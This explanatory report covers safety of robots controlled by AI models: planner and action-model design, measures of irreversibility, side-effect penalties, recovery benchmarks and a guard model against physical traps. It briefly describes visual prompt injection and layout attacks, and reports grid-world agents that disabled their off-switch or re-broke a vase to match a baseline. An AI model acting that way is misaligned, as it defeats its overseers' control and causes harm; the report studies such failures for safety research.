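# Safety of AI-controlled robots: irreversible actions, misread human intent and instructions hidden in what the robot sees

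## How AI models control robots, and what can go wrong

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses the physical world, acts on it and senses the result. Examples include self-driving taxis and robot arms that sort parcels by camera. For decades engineers programmed most robots movement by movement, or trained a separate system for each narrow task. In the 2020s they began to control robots with general-purpose models, which are neural networks that have learned from very large amounts of text and images and can take instructions in ordinary language. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) traces this change from SayCan, a system in which a language model planned the robot's steps, to RT-2, which generated robot movements much as a chatbot generates words.

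Robots controlled by AI models pose safety problems that chatbots do not, and that factory robots repeating one movement behind a fence mostly do not. Some of their physical actions are irreversible, they have only part of the information about what people want, and writing or objects in front of their cameras can redirect them. Engineers respond with fixed limits on motion, checks on plans before the robot carries them out, and several layers of stopping mechanisms.

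### From a spoken command to a moving arm

*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a humanoid robot that is told to "put the watering can into the green bin in the bottom shelf". The robot walks to a table, picks up the can, carries it a few steps to the shelves and puts it in the bin. The robot is Apptronik's Apollo 2, and it is controlled by Gemini Robotics 2, a family of models that Google DeepMind released in July 2026. In a system of this kind, three pieces of software turn the order into movement, and they run at very different speeds.

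The order goes first to the planner, the part of the system that breaks a command into steps and calls the part that moves the robot. Here the planner is Gemini Robotics ER 2 ("ER" for embodied reasoning), a vision-language model (VLM), a type of model that takes images and text and produces text. Its model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), also lists video and audio as inputs and text as the only output, so the planner cannot move anything by itself. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) explains that a developer declares the movement model as a "tool", a function the planner can call by name, and streams the robot's video and audio into the planner. The planner calls the tool with a step such as "pick up the watering can", follows the video to check progress, and calls it again for the next step. It can work out the next step while the robot is still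 busy with the current one.

Parada mentions tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. If that means 300 decisions in five minutes, the rate is about one decision a second.

Each step then goes to a vision-language-action model, or VLA, which turns images and an instruction directly into robot movements. For the small version that runs on the robot itself, Gemini Robotics On-Device, the model card from Google DeepMind (2026) gives the inputs as text, images and proprioception (the robot's readings of its own joint positions), and the outputs as numbers. Li and colleagues write a VLA as a probability distribution over actions, which in slightly simplified notation is

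π(aₜ | o₁ … oₜ, l)

where l is the instruction, o₁ … oₜ is everything the cameras and joint sensors have recorded up to time t, and aₜ is the next action. Most VLAs learn this distribution by imitation. People steer robots through tasks, and training adjusts the model until the demonstrated actions become likely, given the images and instructions that went with them. That training objective contains no term for harm. Unless developers add something else, the model picks up caution only as far as the demonstrators happened to show it.

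Many VLAs output a short sequence of future actions at once, called an "action chunk". In *CLIFT* (2026), a paper on adapting Gemini Robotics On-Device to a humanoid, the model receives two images from the head cameras, one of them wide-angle, along with the body's posture. It outputs target joint angles for the arms and hands, a walking speed and a heading for the next 1.6 seconds. The robot carries out the whole chunk before the model computes the next one from new images. Other VLAs use different intervals.

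The last stage is the motor controller. In the *CLIFT* set-up, this is another neural network, which learned by trial and error to turn those targets into commands for every joint while keeping the robot upright. Controllers of this kind usually run tens of times a second or more, and the electronics in each motor run even faster. The controller deals only with angles, speeds and balance, and has no representation of the watering can or the shelf.

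Google DeepMind's previous generation of models already paired a planner with a VLA, as the Gemini Robotics Team (2025) describes in *Gemini Robotics 1.5*. Many humanoids use the same two-model design, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026). Other robots have no planner and feed the person's instruction straight to a VLA. A planner helps with safety because it outputs a sentence that a person or a program can read before the robot moves. It is much harder to tell that a robot is about to make a mistake from the VLA's output, which is a list of numbers such as joint angles.

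The planner also has to judge from video how much of the task is done, which is still difficult. Hansen and Xu report a test in which the model had to assign video frames to one of five stages of completion, from 0–20% to 80–100%. Gemini Robotics ER 2 was right 57.4% of the time, better than the other models they compared. Guessing would be right about 20% of the time. Many of the errors may be by one stage, which would often do no harm. In a second test, the model had to find the exact moment of an event, such as when to stop pouring coffee. It reached 91.3% accuracy and was off by 0.96 seconds on average. An error of one second doesn't matter when a robot folds towels, but it can cause a spill when the robot is filling a cup with hot coffee and the cup is nearly full.

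### What changes when the output is motion

If a chatbot writes something dangerous, a filter can delete it before anyone reads it, and a reader can still decide to ignore it. Li and colleagues point out that no content filter can correct a movement after the fact. The movement is the harm, and it also has momentum. A machine moving at speed v, whose control system needs t seconds to react and whose brakes slow it at rate a, travels

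v·t + v²/2a

before it stands still. At one metre per second, with one second to react and braking at two metres per second squared, that is 1.25 metres, and the robot covers the first metre of it before the brakes act at all. Whatever the robot is carrying has momentum too. And a robot on two legs may fall on someone if it simply loses power, so even stopping takes some design.

General models do worst on the reaction time in that formula. A large model takes time to compute, and any safety check placed in front of it adds more. Li and colleagues warn that a correct decision can arrive too late to be useful when milliseconds count. Action chunks make movement smoother but worsen this problem. A robot that walks at half a metre per second through a 1.6-second chunk covers 80 centimetres using only images from before it set off. If a child steps into its path in that time, some faster component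 has to detect the child. Hansen and Xu say that safe operation of a physical robot requires sub-second latency. That may be enough for tidying a shelf, but a glass that slides off a 75-centimetre table reaches the floor in about 0.4 seconds.

People choose to use a chatbot, but a household robot works around toddlers, guests, plumbers and pets that haven't agreed to take part and don't know what it will do next. Factories traditionally protected people by keeping them out of the robot's reach, which isn't possible in a kitchen.

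Errors also add up. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, point out that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time is a technical feat, but at 10,000 movements a day it makes 100 mistakes a day. Most of these would be trivial, such as a missed grasp or a crooked towel. But suppose, purely for illustration, that one mistake in 10,000 injures somebody. A single robot would then injure someone about once every 100 days, and a fleet of 1,000 robots would cause about ten injuries a day.

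Even a low error rate can make a robot likely to fail at a long task. If a task takes 300 decisions, each of them right 99% of the time, and any mistake spoils the result, the chance of success is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. To succeed nine times out of ten, the robot would have to get each decision right about 99.965% of the time.

Real robots can do better or worse than this model predicts. Parada says that the Gemini planner can correct itself when a step fails, which raises its chance of success. But mistakes are not independent. Li and colleagues describe how one perception failure can spread through a long sequence of actions. After a bad grasp, the can hangs at an angle that appeared in few or none of the demonstrations, and the next movement starts from there. Retrying also helps only when the robot can repeat the step, which it can after failing to pick up a can but not after failing to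 catch a falling glass.

### Faults, misunderstandings and attacks

Suppose that the watering can ends up emptied over a live power strip. This could have come about in three quite different ways.

The cause may have been a fault, meaning that the order was clear and the plan was right, but the robot's grip slipped, a joint sensor had drifted, or the vision-language-action model (VLA) misjudged the distance to the shelf.

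A robot can misunderstand an instruction and do something nobody wanted, even when every part works as designed. For example, a robot told to "water the plant in the corner" might pour water on a plastic plant that is standing on a power strip.

A robot may also misbehave because someone attacked it. According to Li and colleagues, an attack can come through the words that reach the model, the camera images, the readings from the robot's joints, or the demonstrations the model learned from.

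A 99% success rate means something different for faults, misunderstandings and attacks. Faults are often close to random, so engineers can estimate their rate by testing and reduce it with better parts. Misunderstandings repeat, because a model that misreads a certain kind of request will probably misread it in every home where it runs, however reliable the hardware. For attacks, an average is a poor guide to the risk, since an attacker looks for the one case in a hundred that fails and then produces it on purpose.

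Different causes of harm need different remedies. Asking a question before acting may help a robot clear up a misunderstanding, but it won't fix a worn gripper. A cap on speed or force limits the damage whatever the cause. The causes sometimes overlap. A model's tendency to misread labels is a fault, but an attacker can exploit it by printing a label designed to be misread.

### How many such robots there are

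Robots that run on general models are still rare. Rachman and colleagues note that most deployed robots are single-purpose machines that repeat tasks such as painting cars or assembling circuit boards. The International Federation of Robotics (2026) reported in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* that about 5 million industrial robots were in operation in 2025. Factories installed more than 600,000 of them that year, 59% in China. The federation's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) put 2025 sales of professional service robots at almost 250,000, nearly half of them for transport and logistics, and sales of consumer robots, mostly household machines, at 34.2 million.

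The federation, however, counted only about 7,000 full-size humanoids (taller than 140 centimetres) sold in 2025, and it says most current uses are specialised and often need a person to operate the robot remotely. Its secretary general, Susanne Bieller, told Reuters that many of the humanoids went to research institutions or to companies that use them to collect training data (*Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year*, 2026). Carmakers, among the most eager early customers, were still only running pilots, with a handful of humanoids in a plant or a few dozen at most.

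Sales of humanoid robots have grown quickly in 2026, but estimates of the growth vary. For the first half of the year, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) cites one research firm's count of 19,100 humanoids worldwide, another's of more than 22,000, and a Chinese industry alliance's figure of over 30,000 from Chinese vendors alone. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) cites the market researcher IDC's estimate that China shipped more than 19,000, which implies roughly 24,000 or 25,000 worldwide. Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) reports the highest count, from a Chinese industry body. Different definitions probably explain part of the spread. The federation, for instance, leaves out consumer and military humanoids. Forecasts for the whole of 2026 range from about 82,000,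 which Rachman and colleagues cite, to the 90,000 that Reuters takes from Bank of America.

Even an accurate count of humanoids would not show how many robots run on general models, because a humanoid may follow a pre-programmed dance routine while a plain pair of arms on a bench may run on a VLA. Restrictions on the models also suggest that their use in robots is at an early stage. Any developer can use the Gemini planner, but its model card bars safety-critical uses, such as healthcare and transport, and Google DeepMind offers the VLAs only to early-access partners. There is little accident history to learn from yet, so researchers have to rely largely on laboratory tests and simulation.

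### Three risks

An action is irreversible if the earlier state cannot be restored with reasonable effort or expense. A robot can pick up a dropped towel, but it cannot restore a shattered vase or undo bleach damage to coloured clothes. Such damage has to be prevented before the robot starts to move, which depends on whether the model predicts the consequence and, if it does not, whether something else stops the robot.

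Partial observability means that an agent must act without seeing everything that matters, including what a person wants. The robot's camera can show the green bin, but not that its owner keeps it for dry things and assumed anyone would empty the can first. People fill such gaps from long experience of living with other people, while a robot has to guess or ask.

Visual prompt injection occurs when a model treats text or symbols in a camera image as an instruction, although no authorised person gave it. Vision-language models (VLMs) can read, so the text on a poster or box label reaches the planner along with the owner's order, and the planner may follow the text instead of the order. Making the robot ignore all writing would not solve the problem, because it would also miss warnings such as wet-floor signs.

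## Actions that cannot be undone

A robot that puts a watering can on the wrong shelf can pick it up again. If it empties the can over a power strip, it can mop the floor, but the electronics stay ruined. Most actions fall somewhere between these two, so it helps to have a measure. Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, define the degree of reversibility of an action a, taken in a state s, as

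φ(s, a; K) = max over π of P(the robot gets back to s within K steps, if it takes a and then follows π)

Here a state is a full description of the robot and its surroundings, and π is a policy, a rule that picks the next action in every state. Because of the maximum, φ describes the best possible way back, which the robot may not know. If there is no time limit, an action with φ = 1 is reversible and an action with φ = 0 is irreversible. For a household robot, it makes sense to limit both the time and the cost of restoring the earlier state. An action then counts as irreversible if the chance of doing so within K steps and at a cost of at most C is close to zero.

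Whether damage counts as reversible often depends on the limits chosen. A robot with a cloth can clear water off a tiled floor in five minutes, so that spill is reversible under almost any limits. If the same water soaks into a wooden floor overnight, repairs may take days and cost hundreds of dollars. Nobody can mend a shattered vase invisibly. The owner can replace a supermarket vase for $15, but can't replace an heirloom at any price. A bruise heals in a week or two, but a crushed finger may never work properly again. Nothing can restore the earlier state exactly, if only because time has passed, so somebody also has to decide which differences count.

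Whether an action can be undone also depends on who has to undo it. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes robot tests in which a cart tipped over, a lamp fell into a gap between pieces of furniture, and bits of food scattered into the sink. A person could probably fix all three in a few minutes, but a robot's reach, joints or gripper may not allow the necessary movements.

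Software can do irreversible things too, such as deleting records, submitting forms, sending messages and committing payments (*Designing for Doubt*, 2026). *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) classified 536 tools that software agents can call by how far the agent could restore the earlier state. Of these, 333 do little more than read information. Among the other 203 tools, 115 are in the most severe class, which includes any that deliberately deliver content to outsiders, and only 31 are in the class where the agent can restore the earlier state exactly. The labels are drafts, and when Sufi reviewed 148 of them with an AI's help, the new rating matched the old one for about half, was more severe for 67 and was milder for six.

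According to Waghmare and Sufi, an earlier state can be restored exactly only if there is a full record of it, the agent can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has already seen or acted on the change. A backup of a private file can meet all three conditions, but no full record exists of a physical space such as a kitchen. *Always-On Agents* (2026) contrasts a purchase, which the shop may refund, with a knocked-over glass, where a robot can only limit the consequences. Robots therefore differ from text-only models mainly in how often their mistakes are irreversible and how severe those mistakes are.

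### The point of no return

A state is recoverable if the robot can still finish the task safely from it, or at least get back to safety, with some required probability and within the limits on time and cost. The point of no return is the step that takes the robot out of the recoverable states. It often comes before any damage. A glass that has slid off the edge of a table stays whole until it lands, but most robots cannot catch it. A robot moving too fast to stop before it hits a wall has also passed the point of no return.

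In a long task, a robot can pass the point where its actions can be undone without any step looking wrong. Suppose a robot packing groceries puts the eggs in first, then gently places ten tins on top. Around the sixth tin, an egg cracks. Until then, the robot could have unpacked the box, although each tin made that slower, and a camera checking each placement would have detected no problem. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, describe this pattern in robot manipulation, where every stage looks competent while hidden risk builds up. They count an unrecoverable task state as a safety failure even if nobody gets hurt.

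The control model's apparent certainty doesn't reliably show whether the robot is in trouble. *RESETTLE* (2026) presents a recovery method that samples several proposed movements from the model and intervenes when they disagree. In one failure, a bowl got caught against a drawer, but the proposals still agreed, so the method didn't intervene. This example was selected, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen.

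A planner can also overlook the point of no return because of the way it predicts the future. Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes*, illustrate this with thin ice. The direct way to a goal crosses the ice and takes 10 time steps, and a detour takes 20. On the ice, the robot falls through with probability 0.5 and stays stuck until the episode ends at step 50. Crossing thus takes 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 30 steps on average, and the detour is better. (Crossing would be better if the chance of falling were below 25%.)

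Many planners would cross anyway. They rely on a world model, a neural network that predicts the results of actions. Developers often train it to minimise squared error, which pushes it to predict the average of the possible outcomes. Here, that average is a robot somewhere between safely across and fallen in, so the planner never evaluates the fall itself. If the planner also scores outcomes by distance to the goal, a robot stuck in the ice near the goal scores better than one walking safely round.

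Chowdhury and colleagues' planner samples eight futures for each plan and scores them by estimated travel time, which can differ between going somewhere and coming back. It estimates that falling in takes one step but getting out takes very long, because no robot in the training recordings ever got out. On nine simulated tasks, this planner had the highest average success rate. During training, however, the researchers used the simulator's record of positions, which a real robot would lack, to find moments just before a random outcome, such as when a robot was at the edge of the ice. They showed the model those moments more often.

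### Keeping a way back

Robots that are still learning about their surroundings face the same danger. Standard exploration methods send a robot to the places it knows least about and assume that it can eventually get from any state to any other, a property called ergodicity. This implies that the robot can recover from any mistake, but a helicopter cannot recover from a crash.

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, allow a robot to explore only as long as it keeps a way back. The designer picks a home state and a safety level δ. An exploration policy is acceptable if there is a return policy such that

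P(the robot gets home | it explores until a recall at time T, then follows the return policy) ≥ δ

The probability of getting home covers both chance and the robot's uncertainty about the world. Knowing that a road home exists isn't enough if the robot can't tell which of two roads it is. The rule applies to whole policies rather than to a list of safe places, because a manoeuvre with a small risk may be acceptable once but not fifty times.

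Checking whether an acceptable policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore solve a stricter but easier problem. Their algorithm first computes, for every state, a lower bound on the chance of getting home from there. It then looks for the policy that explores the most, requiring that the bound's expected value at the time of recall be at least δ after a further allowance for uncertainty.

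They tested the algorithm on a simulated rover, using real height maps of a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only 5 degrees, so a crater could trap it. Without the safety rule, the rover soon got stuck in one, and its uncertainty about the terrain, measured as entropy, fell by only 3,214. With the rule, uncertainty fell by 7,680 at δ = 0.98, 12,660 at δ = 0.90 and 35,975 at δ = 0.70, where a higher δ means more caution. Some caution helped the rover explore, because a stuck rover learns little, but a lot of caution gave up most of the gain. The rule also slowed planning from 1.6 seconds a step to roughly 5 to 11. A simpler version that planned with average transition probabilities did as badly as the rover without the rule, because of the same thin-ice problem. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian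 Processes* (2016) later offered similar guarantees with less computation.

A rover only has to return itself to its home state. A household robot can break a vase and still return to its charger, so its home state would also have to include the vase being intact. But if the home state includes everything in the house, the robot can never do ordinary tasks that are irreversible, such as cracking an egg.

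### Putting a price on lost options

A penalty is more flexible than a ban, because a good enough reason can outweigh it. In Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, the agent receives at each step

r − β · d(s; s′)

where r is the reward for the task, s is the state it has just reached, s′ is a baseline state for comparison, d measures how much worse s is than s′, and β sets the price. The measure d depends on reachability, which for states x and y is

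R(x; y) = max over π of E[γᴺ]

where N is the number of steps from x to y and γ is a number no greater than 1. With γ = 1, R is simply the probability of ever getting from x to y.

The obvious penalty is 1 − R(s; s′), called unreachability. It reaches its maximum as soon as one vase breaks, so breaking another 99 costs nothing extra. Krakovna and colleagues instead propose relative reachability, which averages the loss over all n possible states:

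d(s; s′) = (1/n) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Suppose a robot has to bring someone a cup. It earns 10 points for delivering the cup and loses 1 point for every second it takes. The short route takes 4 seconds and passes close to a vase, and the long route takes 7 seconds and avoids it. With no penalty for breaking the vase, the short route scores 6 and the long route 3, so the robot takes the short route even if it is certain to smash the vase.

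Now add relative reachability with γ = 1, and assume that nothing in the room except the vase can change for good. The vase is whole in half of all possible states, and smashing it puts all of those out of reach, so d = ½. If the robot hits the vase with probability p and pays the penalty once, the short route scores 6 − βp/2 on average. The robot switches to the long route when

6 − βp/2 < 3, or β > 6/p

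If a collision is certain, any β above 6 protects the vase. At a one-in-ten risk, β has to exceed 60, and at one in a hundred, 600.

With δ = 0.98 and a home state that includes an intact vase, a return rule like Moldovan and Abbeel's forbids the short route at a one-in-ten risk of breakage and permits it at one in a hundred, however much time the robot saves. But after 100 trips at one in a hundred, the chance of a broken vase is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, so a safety level that seems strict for a single errand can be far too lax over a year.

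Another problem with relative reachability is that it penalizes each broken vase half as much as the one before. The first one to break removes half of the reachable states, the second removes half of the remainder, and the penalty for the tenth is only β/1,024. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states by how much people value them, which could fix the problem, but somebody has to supply the weights.

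Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure lost options by goals rather than states. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent several auxiliary goals besides its task and penalises any action that changes how well it could pursue them. The agent receives

r(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

where Qᵢ(s, a) is the reward it could expect to collect on auxiliary goal i after taking action a, ∅ means doing nothing, and λ sets the price. If smashing the vase removes a fifth of what the robot could achieve on its auxiliary goals, the penalty is λ/5.

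Turner and colleagues tested the method in grid worlds, tiny simulated environments made of squares, and found that as few as five random auxiliary goals could prevent side effects. They attribute this to overlap between goals, since a robot that wrecks a machine becomes worse at almost everything that involves the machine.

The formula penalises gains as well as losses in what the agent can achieve, because an agent that is about to be switched off can achieve more if it disables the switch. A penalty on losses alone does not penalise this. In the tests, an agent penalised only for losses disabled the switch, while one that planned ahead with the full penalty left it alone.

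λ must be chosen carefully. In these tests, reaching the goal was worth 1 point and ended the episode, which reduced the value of every auxiliary goal to zero. Finishing was therefore worth 1 − λ, and agents with λ above 1 never finished. *Calibrating Conservatism* (2026) describes a method that adjusts λ while the system runs and guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This guarantee is more useful for minor damage, such as coffee stains, than for serious injuries, because even one serious injury is too many.

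### Learning from the order of events

A robot also needs a way to tell which actions are irreversible. Anyone can tell that a photograph of an intact vase was taken before one of its shards, but nobody can tell from two photographs of a cup whether it was on the left or the right of a table first. Grinsztajn and colleagues use this difference by training a neural network on pairs of observations from the same run to estimate ψ(x, x′), the probability that x′ comes after x. If ψ is close to 1, the agent goes from x to x′ but hardly ever back.

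For an agent that behaves as in the recordings, the true chance of returning to the state before an action is provably at most twice the chance suggested by the order of events. A suggested chance near zero is therefore good evidence that the action is hard to reverse, but a high one does not guarantee that it can be reversed.

An agent can use the estimate as a penalty or a veto. A simple penalty is c · max(ψ(x, x′) − b, 0), where b is a threshold and c scales the penalty. With a veto, the agent draws new actions until one is reversible enough. An agent with the veto learned to cross a simulated garden without spoiling any grass during training, though it learned more slowly. Another agent, trained with the penalty, learned to solve every level in a set of 1,000 from Sokoban, a puzzle in which one wrong push of a box can make the level unsolvable.

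If a robot always lays the table before it serves the soup, the network can wrongly learn that the opposite order is impossible. Grinsztajn and colleagues rely on agents varying their behaviour enough to avoid this mistake. *Learning to Undo* (2025) points out that comparing only moments close together misses how long some actions take to reverse, and that a single threshold rarely suits every situation. The paper proposes keeping a running estimate of reversibility and rolling the agent back after a misstep, which is easy in a simulator but impossible with a real broken vase. The network also needs some recordings of vases breaking to learn that they don't reassemble themselves.

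### Doing nothing as the baseline

The penalties for lost reachability and lost attainable utility both depend on the baseline, which is the state the agent compares with the present one. Every baseline that Krakovna and colleagues tried has a flaw. In one of their grid worlds, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Eating is irreversible, so an agent that used the starting state as its baseline took the sushi off the belt to prevent it from being eaten.

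Another method compared the present with a world in which the agent had never acted. In a test of this method, the agent earned a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. The agent collected the reward, then put the vase back on the belt to break, because the vase also breaks in the world without the agent.

Both Krakovna's and Turner's teams therefore prefer "stepwise inaction", which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. It prevented both kinds of behaviour in the grid worlds, but it has a serious drawback because it never penalises doing nothing. If a pan of oil starts to smoke, a household robot beside it can stand still without penalty while the kitchen burns.

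Attainable utility preservation can discourage a rescue. If a robot looks far enough ahead to foresee a stove fire, switching off the stove greatly changes what it can achieve later, and the formula penalises both gains and losses in that ability. In one of Turner and colleagues' tests, the agent was supposed to let a moving pallet reach a worker, because stopping it would be interference. If the pallet were about to run the worker over, the agent would receive the same penalty for stopping it. The task reward would have to make the rescue worthwhile, so the designer would need to anticipate the emergency.

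Doing nothing may be dangerous for a machine in motion. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash. If side effects are measured against that crash, spilling coffee in the car brings no penalty. Following the road would be a better baseline, but it is hard to define a baseline like this for every task.

Cooking, cutting and drilling raise a different problem because their purpose is to make an irreversible change. Krakovna and colleagues use the example of an omelette, which a strict ban on irreversible actions would rule out however large the reward. A penalty can allow the omelette, but one large enough to protect the vase in the earlier example can also prevent it. Protecting the vase against a one-in-ten risk takes a β above 60. An egg, like the vase, is either whole or broken, so the penalty for cracking one is β/2, or more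 than 30 points. If an omelette is worth 10 points, the robot won't make it. With β = 15, the penalty falls to 7.5 points and the robot makes the omelette, but it also takes the short route past the vase unless its chance of hitting the vase is above 40%. The formula doesn't distinguish an egg that someone wants broken from a vase that nobody wants broken, so the robot has to get that information from people, for instance by asking.

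The number of possible states is another obstacle. Exact relative reachability compares every pair of states, which Krakovna and colleagues say is impractical beyond grid worlds. Twenty objects with ten possible places each have 10²⁰ arrangements. Attainable utility preservation should scale better because the agent only has to learn how well it can pursue a limited number of goals.

### How often robots recover

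Several teams in 2026 measured how often robots recover when a task goes wrong. For *RoboRecover*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 2,000 simulated situations in which a task had gone wrong partway through, for example because the robot had lost its grip. They count a state as recoverable if the instruction still makes sense and some other control model could complete the task. On LIBERO, one of their two sets of tasks, all six models succeeded at least 85% of the time from a normal start, but the best recovery rate was 64.4%. The model with the highest normal success rate, 98.8%, recovered in 48.0% of cases. High success from a normal start is therefore weak evidence that a robot can recover when something goes wrong.

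These percentages cover only situations from which a group of reference models recovered in 10% to 90% of attempts, and they exclude irreversible damage, so they are not the odds of recovering from an ordinary household mishap. On RoboTwin, the other set of tasks, models recovered from their own failures 15% to 20% of the time, while other models recovered from the same failures 58% to 70% of the time. Some gap is expected because each model had already failed in those runs, but the results still suggest that a second model could help. *RoboRecover* describes a method in which a correction learned from other models briefly takes over. Another method moves the robot back to an earlier, less disturbed state.

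*LIBERO-RECOVER* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts more than 2,000 failure scenarios into four levels, according to whether the robot has to retry an action, adapt it, restore an object or restore the surroundings. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) reports recovery rates of 30.8%, 20.5%, 6.5% and 3.2% for four models tested on an SO-101 robot arm. These rates are based on small numbers, with 6.5% representing 2 recoveries in 31 opportunities. Recovery can also take too long. In *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence*, a robot picked up some corn again but had spent so long retrying that it ran out of time for the task.

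There is much less evidence on permanent damage. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that few studies measure the physical damage robots do. One exception is RoboRisk, a set of 105 mostly simulated tasks that test safety. Six leading AI models controlling a robot arm caused harm in 9% to 77% of the tasks, depending on the model. The choice of model clearly matters, but these figures include harm that could be undone.

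*EmbodiSafety* (2026), another set of tests, requires the robot to call a person after irreversible harm rather than attempt a recovery. It's better to prevent such harm. *Revisable by Design* (2026) argues that if a software agent has taken an action with no exact inverse, even a better model cannot avoid the work of making up for it. Developers can reduce that work only by changing the tools or postponing the irreversible steps. The same applies to a robot that packs groceries. Its owner can give it a rigid case for the eggs, and its developers can make it wait to tape the lid until someone has looked inside the box.

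## Whether models foresee the physical consequences of an action

A robot clearing a desk might pull out a book that holds up a lamp. If its model doesn't predict that the lamp will fall, a penalty for broken lamps won't change what the robot does.

Researchers test whether a model foresees the physical consequences of an action by asking it questions about a scene and grading the answers, or by letting it control a robot and recording what happens. Models have scored far better on the questions, although researchers have mostly questioned large general models and used smaller, specialised ones to control the robots.

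### One order, three layouts

In *EnvTrap*, Liu, Lei and colleagues (2026) let the models control robots. They wrote 143 task templates, each with three layouts of the same objects. In the safe layout for "clear the desk", the robot can remove an object without harm. In the hazardous layout, called the trap, that object supports a heavy one, which falls when the robot removes its support. In the "null trap", the heavy object stands beside the support, at the same average distance as in the trap. The scene looks just as odd, but nothing can fall. If a robot causes harm in the trap but not in the null trap, the unfamiliar look of the scene can't be the reason.

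Liu and colleagues present the traps as attacks by someone who rearranges objects before the robot starts, without changing its software or instructions. The same layout can arise by accident, for example when someone puts a lamp on a pile of books.

Each set of layouts had to pass three checks. The trap layout had to stay stable for 30 simulated seconds if the robot did nothing. The ordinary action had to set off the hazard in that layout and do no harm in the other two. Five volunteers had to find the layouts plausible.

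The researchers tested five action policies, which output movements, and two world models, Cosmos Policy and DreamZero, which can also predict what happens next. Four of the action policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), and the fifth, ACT, is a simpler model that generates movements from vision.

| Model | Success in safe layouts | Harm in traps | Harm in null traps |
|---|---|---|---|
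| OpenVLA | 81.4% | 80.0% | 1.4% |
| π₀ | 95.7% | 92.9% | 0.0% |
| RT-2 | 84.3% | 81.4% | 0.7% |
| RDT | 88.6% | 78.6% | 0.0% |
| ACT | 85.7% | 84.3% | 0.7% |
| Cosmos Policy | 85.7% | 81.4% | 0.7% |
| DreamZero | 80.0% | 86.4% | 0.0% |

The five action policies caused harm in 83.4% of traps on average. All seven models identified the right object every time, but on average 86.1% of their actions in a trap were the same as in the matching safe layout. The two world models can predict what happens next, but this did not help them.

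Each model had about 140 trials, so a harm rate near 83% is uncertain by roughly six percentage points either way. Chance could explain most of the differences between models, but not the gap between traps and null traps.

Three of the seven families of traps test foresight about layout: objects that support others, doors that swing into something, and obstacles in the robot's path. In two other families, the harm comes from carrying an object too fast or gripping it too shallowly. In the remaining two, the instruction itself is dangerous, such as putting plastic into a hot pan. The harm rate was at least 70% for every model in every family, so no single kind of trap explains the average.

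Liu and colleagues repeated the test on physical robots with OpenVLA, π₀ and RDT, using one task from each family and 420 trials per type of layout. The robots succeeded in 59.0% of safe trials and caused harm in 82.4% of traps and 1.2% of null traps. The harm rate in traps can exceed the success rate in safe layouts because causing harm often takes less skill than completing the task. For example, a robot can knock over a glass without getting hold of the cup behind it.

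### Seeing the layout without predicting the result

The action policies can't state a prediction, so Liu and colleagues instead asked language-model planners and world models about consequences. They report near-chance accuracy but give no figure. The models did much better on questions about the layout, such as whether one object supports another. A model may therefore correctly identify that the book is under the lamp but fail to predict what happens when the book is removed.

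Ten volunteers judged 30 of the scenes, half of them traps, from a picture and the robot's instruction. They recognised 96.0% of the traps and 95.3% of the safe scenes, and the majority was right about all 30, so the pictures contain enough information to spot the hazard. Comparing these scores with the robots' harm rate would be unfair, because the volunteers knew they were looking for hazards. A distracted person clearing a desk may also pull out the wrong book. The models' answers to questions about consequences are a better comparison, and the volunteers still did far better.

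### A second model that predicts the outcome

To prevent the harm, Liu and colleagues added a guard, a second model that predicts the outcome of each action. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model (VLM) with about eight billion parameters, on examples that each contained an image, a proposed action, a label of "safe" or "hazardous", and a sentence describing the consequence. When the robot is running, the guard receives the current camera image and the proposed action. If it predicts harm, it blocks the action and the robot must plan again.

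In simulation, the guard reduced the average rate of harm in traps from 83.4% to about 7%. On templates left out of its training, the rate was about 8%. The guard also slightly lowered the robots' average success in safe layouts, from 87.1% to 82.0%.

On physical robots, the guard cut the harm rate from 82.4% to 19.5% and barely changed success in safe layouts. It did worst when an obstacle stood between the robot and its target. Robots still caused harm in 35% to 50% of those trials, depending on the VLA.

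Much of the benefit came from just having a second model look for danger. Without a guard, the harm rate for two of the VLAs, OpenVLA and π₀, averaged about 86%. An untrained Qwen3-VL-8B, prompted to reason about safety, cut this to 20.3%, and the trained version cut it to 7.1%. The trained guard also obstructed safe tasks less, with robots finishing 81.8% of them, compared with 67.2% under the untrained guard.

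These figures are hard to reconcile with the near-chance predictions. The untrained guard prevented about three quarters of the harm and reduced the robots' successes in safe layouts by about a quarter. A model that guessed at random would have hindered safe and harmful actions about equally, so at least one ordinary VLM can predict some consequences with a suitable prompt.

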